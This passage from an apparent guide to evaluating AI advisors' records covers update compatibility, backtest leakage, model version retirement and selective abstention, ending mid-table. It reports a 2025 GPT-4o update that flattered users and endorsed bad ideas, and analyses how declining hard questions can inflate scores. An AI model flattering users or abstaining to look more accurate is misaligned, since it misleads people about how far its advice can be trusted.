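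Updates that raise average accuracy also lose some right answers. Yu and colleagues report that when Gemini Flash Lite went from 3.1 to 3.5, the new version misgraded 5.7% of the cases the old one had graded correctly. That would be a compatibility score (the share of the old version's right answers that the new one keeps) of 0.94. However, they say that invalid answers from early Llama models artificially lowered those models' loss rates, which makes more sense if the rates are shares of all cases. If so, Flash Lite lost about 11% of its right answers and its score is 0.89. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, which has a reported loss rate of 6.7%, the two readings give scores of 0.93 and 0.71.

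Whether losses like these lower overall accuracy depends on how many old errors the update fixes:

new accuracy = old accuracy × compatibility + (1 − old accuracy) × share of old errors fixed.

If the old version was 90% accurate and compatibility is 0.90, the update loses nine percentage points and has to fix nine tenths of the old errors to be as accurate as before. A less accurate old version leaves more errors to fix, which is why Llama's exact matches could rise by more than half despite the losses. Both studies used small or cheap models, and the strongest models may lose fewer right answers.

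### Borrowing from the old record

After an update, a user typically has a long record for the old version and a short one for the new. Clinical researchers face the same problem when they want to use data from an earlier trial of a treatment in a new trial without assuming that the patients are alike. In 2000 Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior, a method that counts each old result as a fraction of a new one.

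Take an old version that got 180 of 200 answers right and a new version that has got 14 of 20 right. With a uniform prior, the plausibility of a long-run accuracy *p* for the new version is proportional to

[*p*¹⁸⁰(1 − *p*)²⁰]ᵃ × *p*¹⁴(1 − *p*)⁶,

where *a* is the weight on the old record, between 0 and 1. Raising the old part to the power *a* has the same effect as multiplying its counts by *a*. The estimated accuracy is therefore

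(180*a* + 14 + 1) / (200*a* + 20 + 2).

| Weight on the old record | The old record counts as | Estimated accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 68% | 48% to 85% |
| 0.1 | 18 right out of 20 | 79% | 65% to 89% |
| 1 | 180 right out of 200 | 88% | 83% to 92% |

The bottom row has the narrowest range only because it assumes the update changed nothing. That assumption looks doubtful, since a version that was 90% accurate would get 14 or fewer out of 20 right only about 1% of the time.

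The new version's 20 answers aren't enough by themselves to determine how much weight to give the old record. A weight of about 0.02 predicts them best, but only 1.6 times as well as ignoring the old record and nearly six times as well as counting it in full. The answers are therefore some evidence against full weight, but almost no help in choosing between a small weight and zero.

### Setting the weight from past updates

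The history of earlier updates can help. The old version's score can differ from the new version's true accuracy for two reasons. One is luck, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for *n* old answers. The other is the change between versions. If updates typically change accuracy by *τ* in either direction, that adds a variance of *τ*². A suitable weight makes the discounted record as uncertain as the two together:

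*a* = 1 / (1 + *nτ*²/(*p*(1 − *p*))).

Here is the result for the 180 out of 200, with *p* set to 90%.

| Typical change per update | Weight | Old answers count as | Estimate with 14 of 20 new answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 | 200 | 88% |
| 2 points | 0.53 | 106 | 86% |
| 5 points | 0.15 | 31 | 81% |
| 10 points | 0.04 | 9 | 74% |

A weight of one tenth would suit typical changes of a little over six points. Under the formula, the old version's marked answers never count for more than *p*(1 − *p*)/*τ*² answers from the new one, however many the user has marked. With typical changes of five points, that limit is 36 answers. So after the first few hundred, marking more answers from a version that will soon be replaced tells the user very little about its successor.

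To estimate *τ*, the user can average the squared changes in past updates and subtract the part due to luck. Suppose four earlier updates changed the score by +6, −3, +8 and −5 points, and the user tested each version on 200 separate questions. The squares average 33.5. Luck alone would produce about 9, since each change is the difference between two scores that each have a variance of 4.5. That leaves 24.5, so *τ* is about five points and the weight is about 0.15. But with only four updates, the usual 95% range for the variance allows any weight from about 0.02 to 0.6.

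The weight an old record deserves can differ greatly between model families. In the table of relevance grades above, Gemini Flash changed by about 3 points per update and GPT Mini by about 8. If those changes are typical, a Gemini Flash record is worth at most about 260 answers from the next version, and a GPT Mini record at most about 36. All three GPT Mini changes were downward. When updates tend to move accuracy in one direction, the user should shift the old estimate by the average change before discounting it.

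Using other updates in this way is a form of partial pooling, estimating one advisor's accuracy partly from the records of related advisors. It works best when the coming update resembles the earlier ones, but a company might release anything from a small adjustment to a completely new model under the old name. Even small adjustments can do harm. *ReCatcher* (2025), a study of code generation, found that merging a model with a general-purpose one could reduce the logical correctness of its code by up to 18%.

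### Testing the new version on old questions

Users can give the new version the same 200 questions and mark its answers at once, without waiting for new questions to resolve. This also provides the compatibility score and shows where the two versions differ. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the instructions or the underlying documents change. The answers may be worded differently, as long as they contain no new factual errors or other failures.

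Providers sometimes change a hosted model without changing its version name, so users should also rerun the test at regular intervals. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests grouping the tests by type of risk and blocking an update if it fails the tests in any group. In exploratory trials, tests of this kind revealed drops in performance that did not show up in overall scores. The doctor in the first example would have needed a separate test for elderly patients.

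Testing a new version on old questions, called backtesting, can give misleading results if the outcomes were in its training data. When asked to "forecast" an election held months before its release, it can reproduce the result from that data. Telling it to ignore the result is not a reliable fix, because the user can't check whether it did.

Even modest leakage can reverse a comparison. Suppose the old version is right on 82% of forecasting questions and the new one on only 80%. If the new version has read the outcomes of 30% of the test questions and gets all of those right, it will score

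30% + 70% × 80% = 86%.

Leakage can make the new version look four points better than the old one when it is really two points worse. It also raises the compatibility score, since a model that has memorized the outcomes will rarely miss a question that the old version got right.

The safest test uses only questions whose outcomes became known after the new version's training data ended. For a recent model, that may leave just a few weeks of questions. If the new version can search the web, the user also has to block later articles and old pages updated since. The choice of questions can also leak information. If a backtest in 2026 includes a resolved question about whether something will happen before 2030, the answer is almost certainly "yes", because the question couldn't resolve to "no" until 2030.

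A user can check for leakage by comparing the two versions' scores on questions settled before and after the new version's training data ended. If the new version leads by ten points on the earlier questions and by one point on the later ones, it has probably seen some of the earlier outcomes. The old version's scores show whether the later questions are harder, provided that its own training data ended before any of the questions were settled.

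Some prior knowledge is a fair advantage in a test because it also helps users. A model that has read a statute, for example, is a better advisor on what the statute says. Questions about private contracts carry little risk of leakage if nobody published the answers. The risk is greatest for forecasts, because a model tested on past events may have read the outcomes, which it can't do when someone needs advice about the future.

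### When the old record is too pessimistic

So far the danger has been that an old record makes a new version look too good. It can also make it look too bad, as the contests that Metaculus runs between AI systems and professional forecasters show. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models. For a yes-or-no question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

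100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well. If the professionals forecast 60% and the bots forecast 49%, the bots score about −20.

| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 |
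| May–August 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead over the bots fell from 20 points in spring 2025 to 0.26 points, a statistical tie, in summer 2026. Wilson treats all six seasons as one series. Nearly all of the drop had happened by spring 2026, when the method of comparison was essentially the same as a year earlier. In both springs, Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on questions the professionals didn't answer, then compared the two teams on questions both had answered, 93 in 2025 and 99 in 2026.

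Multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst, fell from 17 to 9, but this change in the mix of questions explains little of the improvement. Applying the 2026 scores for each type of question to the 2025 mix gives the bots an average of about −1.6 instead of −1.25. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since the improvement is about four times its standard error.

The questions may also have been more predictable in 2026, which would bring the two teams' forecasts closer together whatever their skill. Scores did vary much less from question to question than in 2025, but that would also happen if the bots had become more like the professionals. Whether the teams were "nearly level" also depends on the measure. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals still did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger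 margins. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot that spring, but only four did by summer.

The series follows the best bots of each season, so it is better evidence about the field than about any one product's updates. The newest model didn't always score highest. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran many models with the same instructions, and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points per question against the other models, compared with 11.3 for GPT-5.1 and 8.5 for the much older o3. The ranges for these scores overlap, so the order could be luck.

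A user could not have foreseen the jump from past updates. The bots' scores changed by +2.4, −8.8 and −2.3 over the first four seasons. Luck alone would typically produce changes of about seven points, so the method above would estimate *τ* as zero and give the old results full weight. It would predict a score of about −15 for spring 2026, but the bots scored −1.25. A user with only a few noisy past updates should therefore assume that the next one could bring a larger change than any so far.

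Delays in publishing results keep old records in use even longer. Metaculus published the spring 2025 results in October 2025, and the next comparison with professionals came out on 2 September 2026. When Good Judgment argued in the summer of 2026 that AI had not caught up with superforecasters, it cited the professionals' large lead in Metaculus's contests. By then the latest published figures were more than a year old, and the bots had already almost closed the gap on questions resolved by May.

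## What happens to a record when a company changes or retires a model?

A user can discount an old version's record only if they know that a new version has replaced it. Users can't learn this from product names such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because each has covered many models. Programmers use longer, more exact names when they send requests through an API, the interface that lets one program call another. Only some of these names always lead to the same model.

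### Fixed names and moving names

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one pinned version, and any update gets a new ID. A record collected under claude-opus-5 therefore belongs to one set of weights for as long as the ID works. Anthropic also accepts short aliases for some earlier models, which point to the newest dated version. In 2025 it usually moved an alias to a new version within a week of its release, and its *Models overview* advised customers to use exact versions in finished products.

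OpenAI's model name chat-latest points to whichever model ChatGPT subscribers currently get. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists five replacements between 5 May and 24 November 2026, or about one every six weeks. Someone grading 50 answers a month under that name would have graded about 67 from each model before OpenAI replaced it. Their record would now be an average over six models, five of which are no longer available under that name.

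Users can expect the model behind a "latest" name to change, but the model behind a dated name can change too, even though the date suggests a fixed version. In April 2025 Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. That name led to a newer preview from 6 May and to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro from 26 June, so it covered three models in under three months.

Google now redirects requests for finished versions too. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it was redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to the same Flash model since 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a request for a retired model fails, so the customer finds out at once. A redirected request returns a normal-looking answer, which the customer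 may add to the wrong version's record.

### Changes around the model

Some products choose a model for each question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasoned longer. Suppose the slow model is right 95% of the time and the fast one 75%. If the router sends 70% of questions to the slow model, the product is right 89% of the time. If the company cuts that share to 40% to save money, accuracy falls to 83%, although neither model has changed. Users can correct the old record for this change only if they know which model gave each answer.

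A company can also change what a model says by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions added to every conversation. In May 2025 someone at xAI altered the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. An advisor's performance also depends on its tools. If it loses web search, it may be much worse on this week's news but just as good at arithmetic, so part of its record still applies.

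Even a pinned version runs on software that the company can change. Anthropic guarantees that the weights and configuration will stay the same, but it notes that updates to its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Many such updates are harmless, as when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 without changing the weights. But in September OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, three days after releasing them, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. A record on image tasks from those three days would understate how well both models handle images now.

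The old record should count for less after a model's weights change. If the weights stay the same, most of the record usually still applies, but the exceptions can be serious and the company may take weeks to find them.

### Changed answers under an unchanged name

The best-known study of this problem shows how easy it is to misread a change in accuracy. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, but every number in their test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". A model that always answered "prime" would score 100% on the original test without checking anything. Chen and colleagues then tested both versions on equal numbers of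 primes and composites, and accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. That is still a large drop, and the March score suggests that the earlier version was doing more than guessing.

They also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. A person copying the code by hand would hardly have noticed them, but software that ran the answers automatically would have failed. So whether the old record still held depended on how the customer used the answers.

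Both versions had dated names in the API, so developers could have kept using the March one. But it is too late to rerun the comparison, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives shutdown dates of 26 March 2026 for the March version and 23 October 2026 for the June one.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. A change in how readily an advisor agrees with users can greatly affect how useful its advice is, with little effect on its score on a test of factual questions.

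In September 2025, after weeks of complaints that Claude had got worse, Anthropic reported three overlapping faults in its serving software. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third interfered with how the system chose each next word. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of high demand but admitted that its evaluations had missed what users were reporting.

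The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point, too little for almost any user to detect by marking answers. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests. It also affected some users more than others, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests go there too. For those users, Claude's general record was a poor guide, even though the model's name and weights were the same as everyone else's.

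### Detecting a change without marking answers

Finding out that a model has changed takes far fewer questions than finding out whether it has got worse, because nobody has to know the right answers. Suppose a customer asks a pinned version the same 200 yes-or-no questions every week. Language models choose their words partly at random, so perhaps 3% of the answers, or six on average, differ from the reference set even when nothing has changed. If a change in the serving software raises the rate to 10%, the average rises to 20. An alarm that goes off at 13 or more changed answers would do so by chance in less than 1% of weeks and would catch the change over 95% of the time.

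Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a more general test in 2024 for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The test compares a commercial API's answers with those from the original weights. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. They then checked 31 API services that offered Llama models, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the weights Meta had released. Some of these services may have compressed the model to save memory, and a difference doesn't prove that the answers were worse.

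Will Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that tests based on text alone struggled to detect subtler substitutions, such as a compressed copy of the model or a different model used for only some requests. The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word give more evidence of a switch, but companies often withhold them. OpenAI doesn't provide them for GPT-6 Astra.

Repeating a test exactly has also become harder. Developers used to set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word almost every time. Astra doesn't accept custom values, Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October. Customers now have to measure how much the answers normally vary before they can recognise unusual variation. They can't compare a closed model with its original weights, so they can detect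 only changes that happen after they start testing.

### How long versions last

Readers can use the retirement lists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to work out how long a record stays usable. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, among others. The table covers general-purpose models. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it counts a version's lifetime from the date in the version's name, which can be a few weeks before its release. For Google, a version's lifetime ends when its name starts to refer to another model or stops working.

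| Company | Versions | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six versions dated 2025, Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5 | 12 to 15 months | 60 to 62 days since December 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 16 to 21 months | 6 months (3 for GPT-4.1) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 16 and 17 months | 103 and 29 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 4 Argon | 2 to 5 months | 0 to 14 days |
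| Microsoft | OpenAI models up to GPT-5.1 | usually 18 months | date set at launch |
| Microsoft | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 12 months | date set at launch |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It gave about six months' notice for two of its retirements in 2025, but all six notices since December 2025 have been within two days of the 60-day minimum. The median lifetime of a model version has also fallen, from about 16 months for versions dated 2024 to 13 months for those dated 2025.

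Anthropic's published earliest retirement dates are a better planning guide than the notices. Anthropic has since retired seven versions that it listed as active in late 2025. None was retired before its earliest date, and five were retired within about two months after it.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. On 14 October 2026, it gave customers three months' notice for the remaining GPT-4o versions and GPT-4.1. That is half the minimum for generally available models, unless OpenAI no longer counts them as such. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI didn't cite any in its list of retirements.

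A company can withdraw a preview model while researchers are still studying it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025 and removed it from the API on 14 July. When ForecastBench's organisers discussed the model's forecasting results that October, API customers could no longer get new forecasts from it.

Google's notices have been the least predictable. On 18 September 2026 Google told customers that the Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November, 29 days before redirecting requests. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and will start redirecting its requests to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December, nine weeks later.

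Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch and doesn't extend it. By default, it upgrades many customers to a newer version. They can delay the upgrade until the retirement date or turn upgrades off, in which case the service stops on that date. Turning upgrades off is better for a customer who wants a record of only one version, because requests then fail after retirement instead of going to another model.

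The same model can also stay available longer from one seller than from another. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, but Microsoft said in June that it would retire the model on 6 February 2027. The extra time helps only customers who already use GPT-5 through Microsoft, because Microsoft closes most versions to new customers after a year. Switching sellers also changes the software that runs the model, so the customer should repeat some old questions to check that the answers match.

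### Keeping the weights

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. A user who downloads one can run it for as long as they have suitable hardware, and no company can replace it. Renting access to the same model doesn't give that protection. For example, Microsoft's list includes end dates for hosted copies of Llama and DeepSeek models.

Running a large model is expensive. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can't hold that much. Storing each parameter in one byte would make the model fit, but the compressed model is a new version and needs its own tests. To preserve a record, the user also has to keep the system prompt, settings and software used to run the model.

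In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, though it does not release the weights. It retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Its reasons for preserving the weights include research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that the models have interests.

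Claude Opus 3 was the first model Anthropic retired under this policy, on 5 January 2026. It remains available to paying users of the company's chat service and, on request, through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic does not promise to do the same for every model, but it hopes eventually to make its older models available again.

Preserved weights do little for a customer who relied on the old version if outsiders can't run them. The old version's record is still accurate, but the customer can no longer consult that version. Preservation does make it possible to investigate later why a version gave harmful advice, if the company cooperates and has also kept the prompt and software.

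Old versions also provide a fixed standard for judging how hard questions are. ForecastBench used such a standard to compare GPT-4.5 with superforecasters. Anthropic could use its preserved models in the same way, but outside researchers would need access to them.

### What users said they lost with GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users after protests. Some users had told the company that they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI announced the second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out 15 days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that some had become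 attached to its people-pleasing manner.

None of these complaints was mainly about accuracy. People who had used GPT-4o for a year or more had learned what to ask it and how to read its answers, and a higher test score for its successor didn't replace that knowledge. But a pleasing manner can make an advisor seem more reliable than it is, so their preference for GPT-4o is weak evidence that its advice was better.

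The case also shows how much less control chat users have than API customers. GPT-4o stayed in the API, where its last versions run until 14 January 2027. OpenAI says it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four months after releasing it, but API customers can use it until 1 April 2027.

### Before the old version goes

A customer who wants a usable record should log each answer with its date, the exact model name in the request and the name the API returned, along with the system prompt, tools, settings and seller. It is safer to keep this log and the test questions in one's own files than on a provider's platform. OpenAI, for example, made its platform for running such tests read-only in the autumn of 2026 and scheduled its closure for 30 November.

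The next step is to put the same questions to the old version and its replacement. How much we can learn from this depends on how long both are available. The table assumes 50 questions a month, with exactly one version right on 15% of them. It uses the same standard test we used to compare 85% with 80%.

| Time with both versions | Shared questions | Smallest gap reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
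| 14 days (notice for Gemini 4 Argon) | 23 | none |
| 60 days (Anthropic's minimum notice) | 100 | 11 points |
| 4 months (Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5) | 200 | 8 points |
| 6 months (OpenAI's minimum for most models) | 300 | 6 points |

Claude Opus 4.5 retires on 22 January 2027, 60 days after Anthropic's notice. Its recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, came out in September, so a customer who started comparing the two models then could test both on twice as many questions as one who waited for the notice.

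Customers can do much better than this by asking the questions faster. The old version has to be available only when it answers, not when the outcome is known. In the last week before a retirement, a customer could ask both versions 500 questions about the coming year, store the answers, and score them as the outcomes become known. Both versions need to answer on the same day with the same information, or the one that answers later will have an advantage.

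To compare two versions' accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, a customer needs to mark only the questions that the versions answer differently. If they give different answers to 40 of 1,000 questions, their accuracy on that set can't differ by more than four percentage points, and marking those 40 gives the exact difference. If the new version is right on 25 of them and the old one on 15, the new version is one point more accurate on the set, and the customer has a list of 15 questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

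## What if the advisor chooses which questions to answer?

Two versions of an advisor are easy to compare when both answer every question, but many advisors answer only some. People on forecasting websites pick questions from a list, AI systems sometimes say they don't know, and companies decide which test results to publish. All of this can make a record look better than the advisor is, even if every answer in it is genuine and marked correctly.

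### Better scores from fewer answers

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that forecasters can improve an average Brier score by skipping questions even when they know the exact probability. Suppose a forecaster's average so far is 0.09. If an event has a true probability of *q* and the forecaster says *q*, the squared error will be (1 − *q*)² with probability *q*, and *q*² with probability 1 − *q*. The expected score is

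*q*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)*q*² = *q*(1 − *q*) × [(1 − *q*) + *q*] = *q*(1 − *q*).

This equals 0.09 when *q* is 10% or 90% and is higher for everything in between, peaking at 0.25 when *q* is 50%. Any question in that range therefore has an expected score worse than the forecaster's average, so someone who wants a low average should skip it. Yet an exact forecast of 30% could be very useful to a person who would otherwise have guessed 70%.

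Forecasts between 30% and 70% make the average worse whatever happens. For a forecast *p* below one half, the best result is that the event doesn't happen, which gives a squared error of *p*². For a forecast above one half, the best result is that it does happen, which gives (1 − *p*)². Both errors are larger than 0.3² = 0.09 when *p* is between 30% and 70%.

Choosing which questions to answer can change a forecaster's score a lot. Suppose half of a site's questions have a true probability of 5% and half have 40%. A perfect forecaster who answers all of them can expect a score of 0.144. A perfect forecaster who skips the 40% questions can expect 0.048.

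Some contests subtract the crowd's score from the forecaster's, but averaging these differences has a similar flaw. If the crowd gives 5% to an event that a forecaster knows won't happen, a forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by about 0.05 or more per question, so answering this question perfectly would lower their average lead.

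Questions that can close early cause a different distortion. When Sempere and Lawsen wrote, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's errors over the time a question stayed open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister will resign within two weeks, and otherwise the question will run for a year and resolve to "no". The forecasts from the first two weeks make up the whole score if the minister resigns, but only 2/52 of it if not. Someone who says *p* for two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

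0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²,

which is lowest when *p* is 74%. The honest forecast is 10%. Weighting by the time for which the question could have stayed open removes the incentive.

### Forty missing answers

A count of right answers is also incomplete when the advisor declines some questions. Suppose an advisor gets 100 yes-or-no questions, declines 40, and is right on 54 of the other 60, or 90%. Its accuracy on all 100 could be anything from 54%, if it would have got every declined question wrong, to 94%, if it would have got them all right. The width of this range is the share of questions declined, so a longer record doesn't narrow it if that share stays the same. With 540 right out of 600 and another 400 declined, the range is still 54% to 94%.

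Assumptions can narrow the range of possible accuracy. An advisor that declines questions it finds hard is probably no more than 90% accurate on them, which lowers the upper limit to 90%. If it would do at least as well on them as a coin toss, the lower limit rises to 74%. Picking ten of the 40 declined questions at random and requiring a best guess on each is safer than relying on these assumptions. If five of the ten are right, the estimated accuracy on all 100 questions is 74%, with a range of roughly 64% to 84%.

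Someone deciding whether to act on an answer the advisor has just given should use the 90%, as long as the advisor still declines the same kinds of question. Someone choosing an advisor for all their questions also needs to know about the other 40. If the vendor makes the product decline less often, the 90% no longer applies to its answers.

### Useful abstention and flattering abstention

Abstention is useful when an advisor declines the questions it would get wrong. It can improve a published figure even when the advisor doesn't do this, but then it only makes the advisor look better. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models.

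| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 5% | 80% |
| Accuracy on those | 99% | 90% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |

A vendor could advertise either model as the better one. Neither of the last two rows shows which model is better at declining questions it would get wrong, because B might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. Even declining at random reduces the number of wrong answers. An advisor that is right 80% of the time makes 20 errors per 100 questions. If it declines half the questions at random, it makes about ten errors, but the answers it does give are still only about 80% correct.

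The choice between A and B depends on what errors cost. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score in which a right answer earns 1 − *τ*, a wrong one costs *τ*, and declining earns nothing. The average per question is then

share of questions answered × (accuracy on those − *τ*),

so *τ* is the accuracy at which answering breaks even. In the game with Marvin, where a right label earned 4 cents and a wrong one cost 16, *τ* was 0.8. At that level B scores 0.08 and A scores less than 0.01. A is the better choice only if *τ* is above about 0.89, which means that an error costs more than eight times what a right answer earns.

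Most tests score both declining and answering wrongly as zero, so a model that always guesses does best. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise declining. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

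Models have improved a great deal since then. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answered 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. So it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's rise on the company's overall index partly to fewer hallucinations. But on an earlier 2026 leaderboard, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that knows very little can get a rate near zero by declining nearly every question,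 so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

### The curve of error against coverage

A fairer test measures the error rate at many levels of caution instead of one. The tester has the advisor answer every question and state its confidence, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and works out the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on. The share of answers included is called coverage, and the error rate among them is called risk. If the advisor's confidence is informative, risk falls as coverage falls. If risk stays the same at every level of coverage, the advisor might as well decline questions at random.

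Researchers call choosing which questions to answer selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, given how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) drew such curves for 20 models on 524 questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, which gives four levels of confidence.

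| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 71.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of these four models when they answered every question, but Sonnet and GPT-5.4 were more accurate than Gemini when each model answered only half. When Sonnet answered only 30% of the questions, its accuracy reached 98.7%.

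DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as it became more selective, and at 10% coverage only 11.3% of its answers were right. It withdrew 82% of its answers, and 98.6% of those were correct. Perhaps it misunderstood the options. Its choices were still very informative, because a user who knew its record could have trusted the answers it withdrew and rejected the ones it kept.

Confidence had only four levels, so many answers tied, and the results at low coverage may depend partly on how the analysis ordered the ties. How well the models chose which questions to decline also varied by subject. Sonnet's confidence was the most informative overall, but on one of the six types of task it was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

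Some questions have no right answer because they leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason at length made them more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones, and that larger models were no better at declining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in reasoning models compared with ordinary versions of the same models, though four of the six pairs accounted for the result.

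Developers can train a model to decline, or they can leave the model alone and withhold its less confident answers. To compare the two approaches, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate at coverage *c* into parts:

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *D*.

Here *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *D* is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. *A* is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered.

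Suppose the advisor that declined 40 questions would have got 20 of them wrong. Then *r*₀ is 26%, *D* is 50% and, with no extra training, *A* is zero. The formula gives 43.3% − 33.3% = 10%, which matches the six errors in 60 answers. If the advisor had declined questions at random, *D* would have been 26% and the risk would have stayed at 26%.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to three open models on three sets of factual questions. TruthRL, a method that trains models to decline questions, had an average *D* of 84%. Withholding the original models' answers based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words gave 59%. A stronger check, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning, gave 85%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from better answers.

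Users can try a rough form of the stronger check on any advisor by asking a question several times and distrusting answers that change. They can also choose how strict to be, whereas training fixes how often a model declines to answer.

### Repairs for a selective record

The most direct fix is to compare advisors only on questions they all answered. If each advisor answers only a few questions, little overlap remains. For this reason, the US National Hurricane Center compares only models that were available at least two thirds of the time. If all the advisors skip the hard questions, the comparison can't show how well they would answer them.

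Difficulty adjustment makes use of the other questions too. ForecastBench's version for its dataset questions, which Bastani and colleagues call a two-way fixed effects model, treats each squared error as a sum:

squared error = forecaster's level + question's difficulty + luck.

Suppose three forecasters have these average squared errors.

| Forecaster | Easy questions | Hard questions | Raw average |
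|---|---|---|---|
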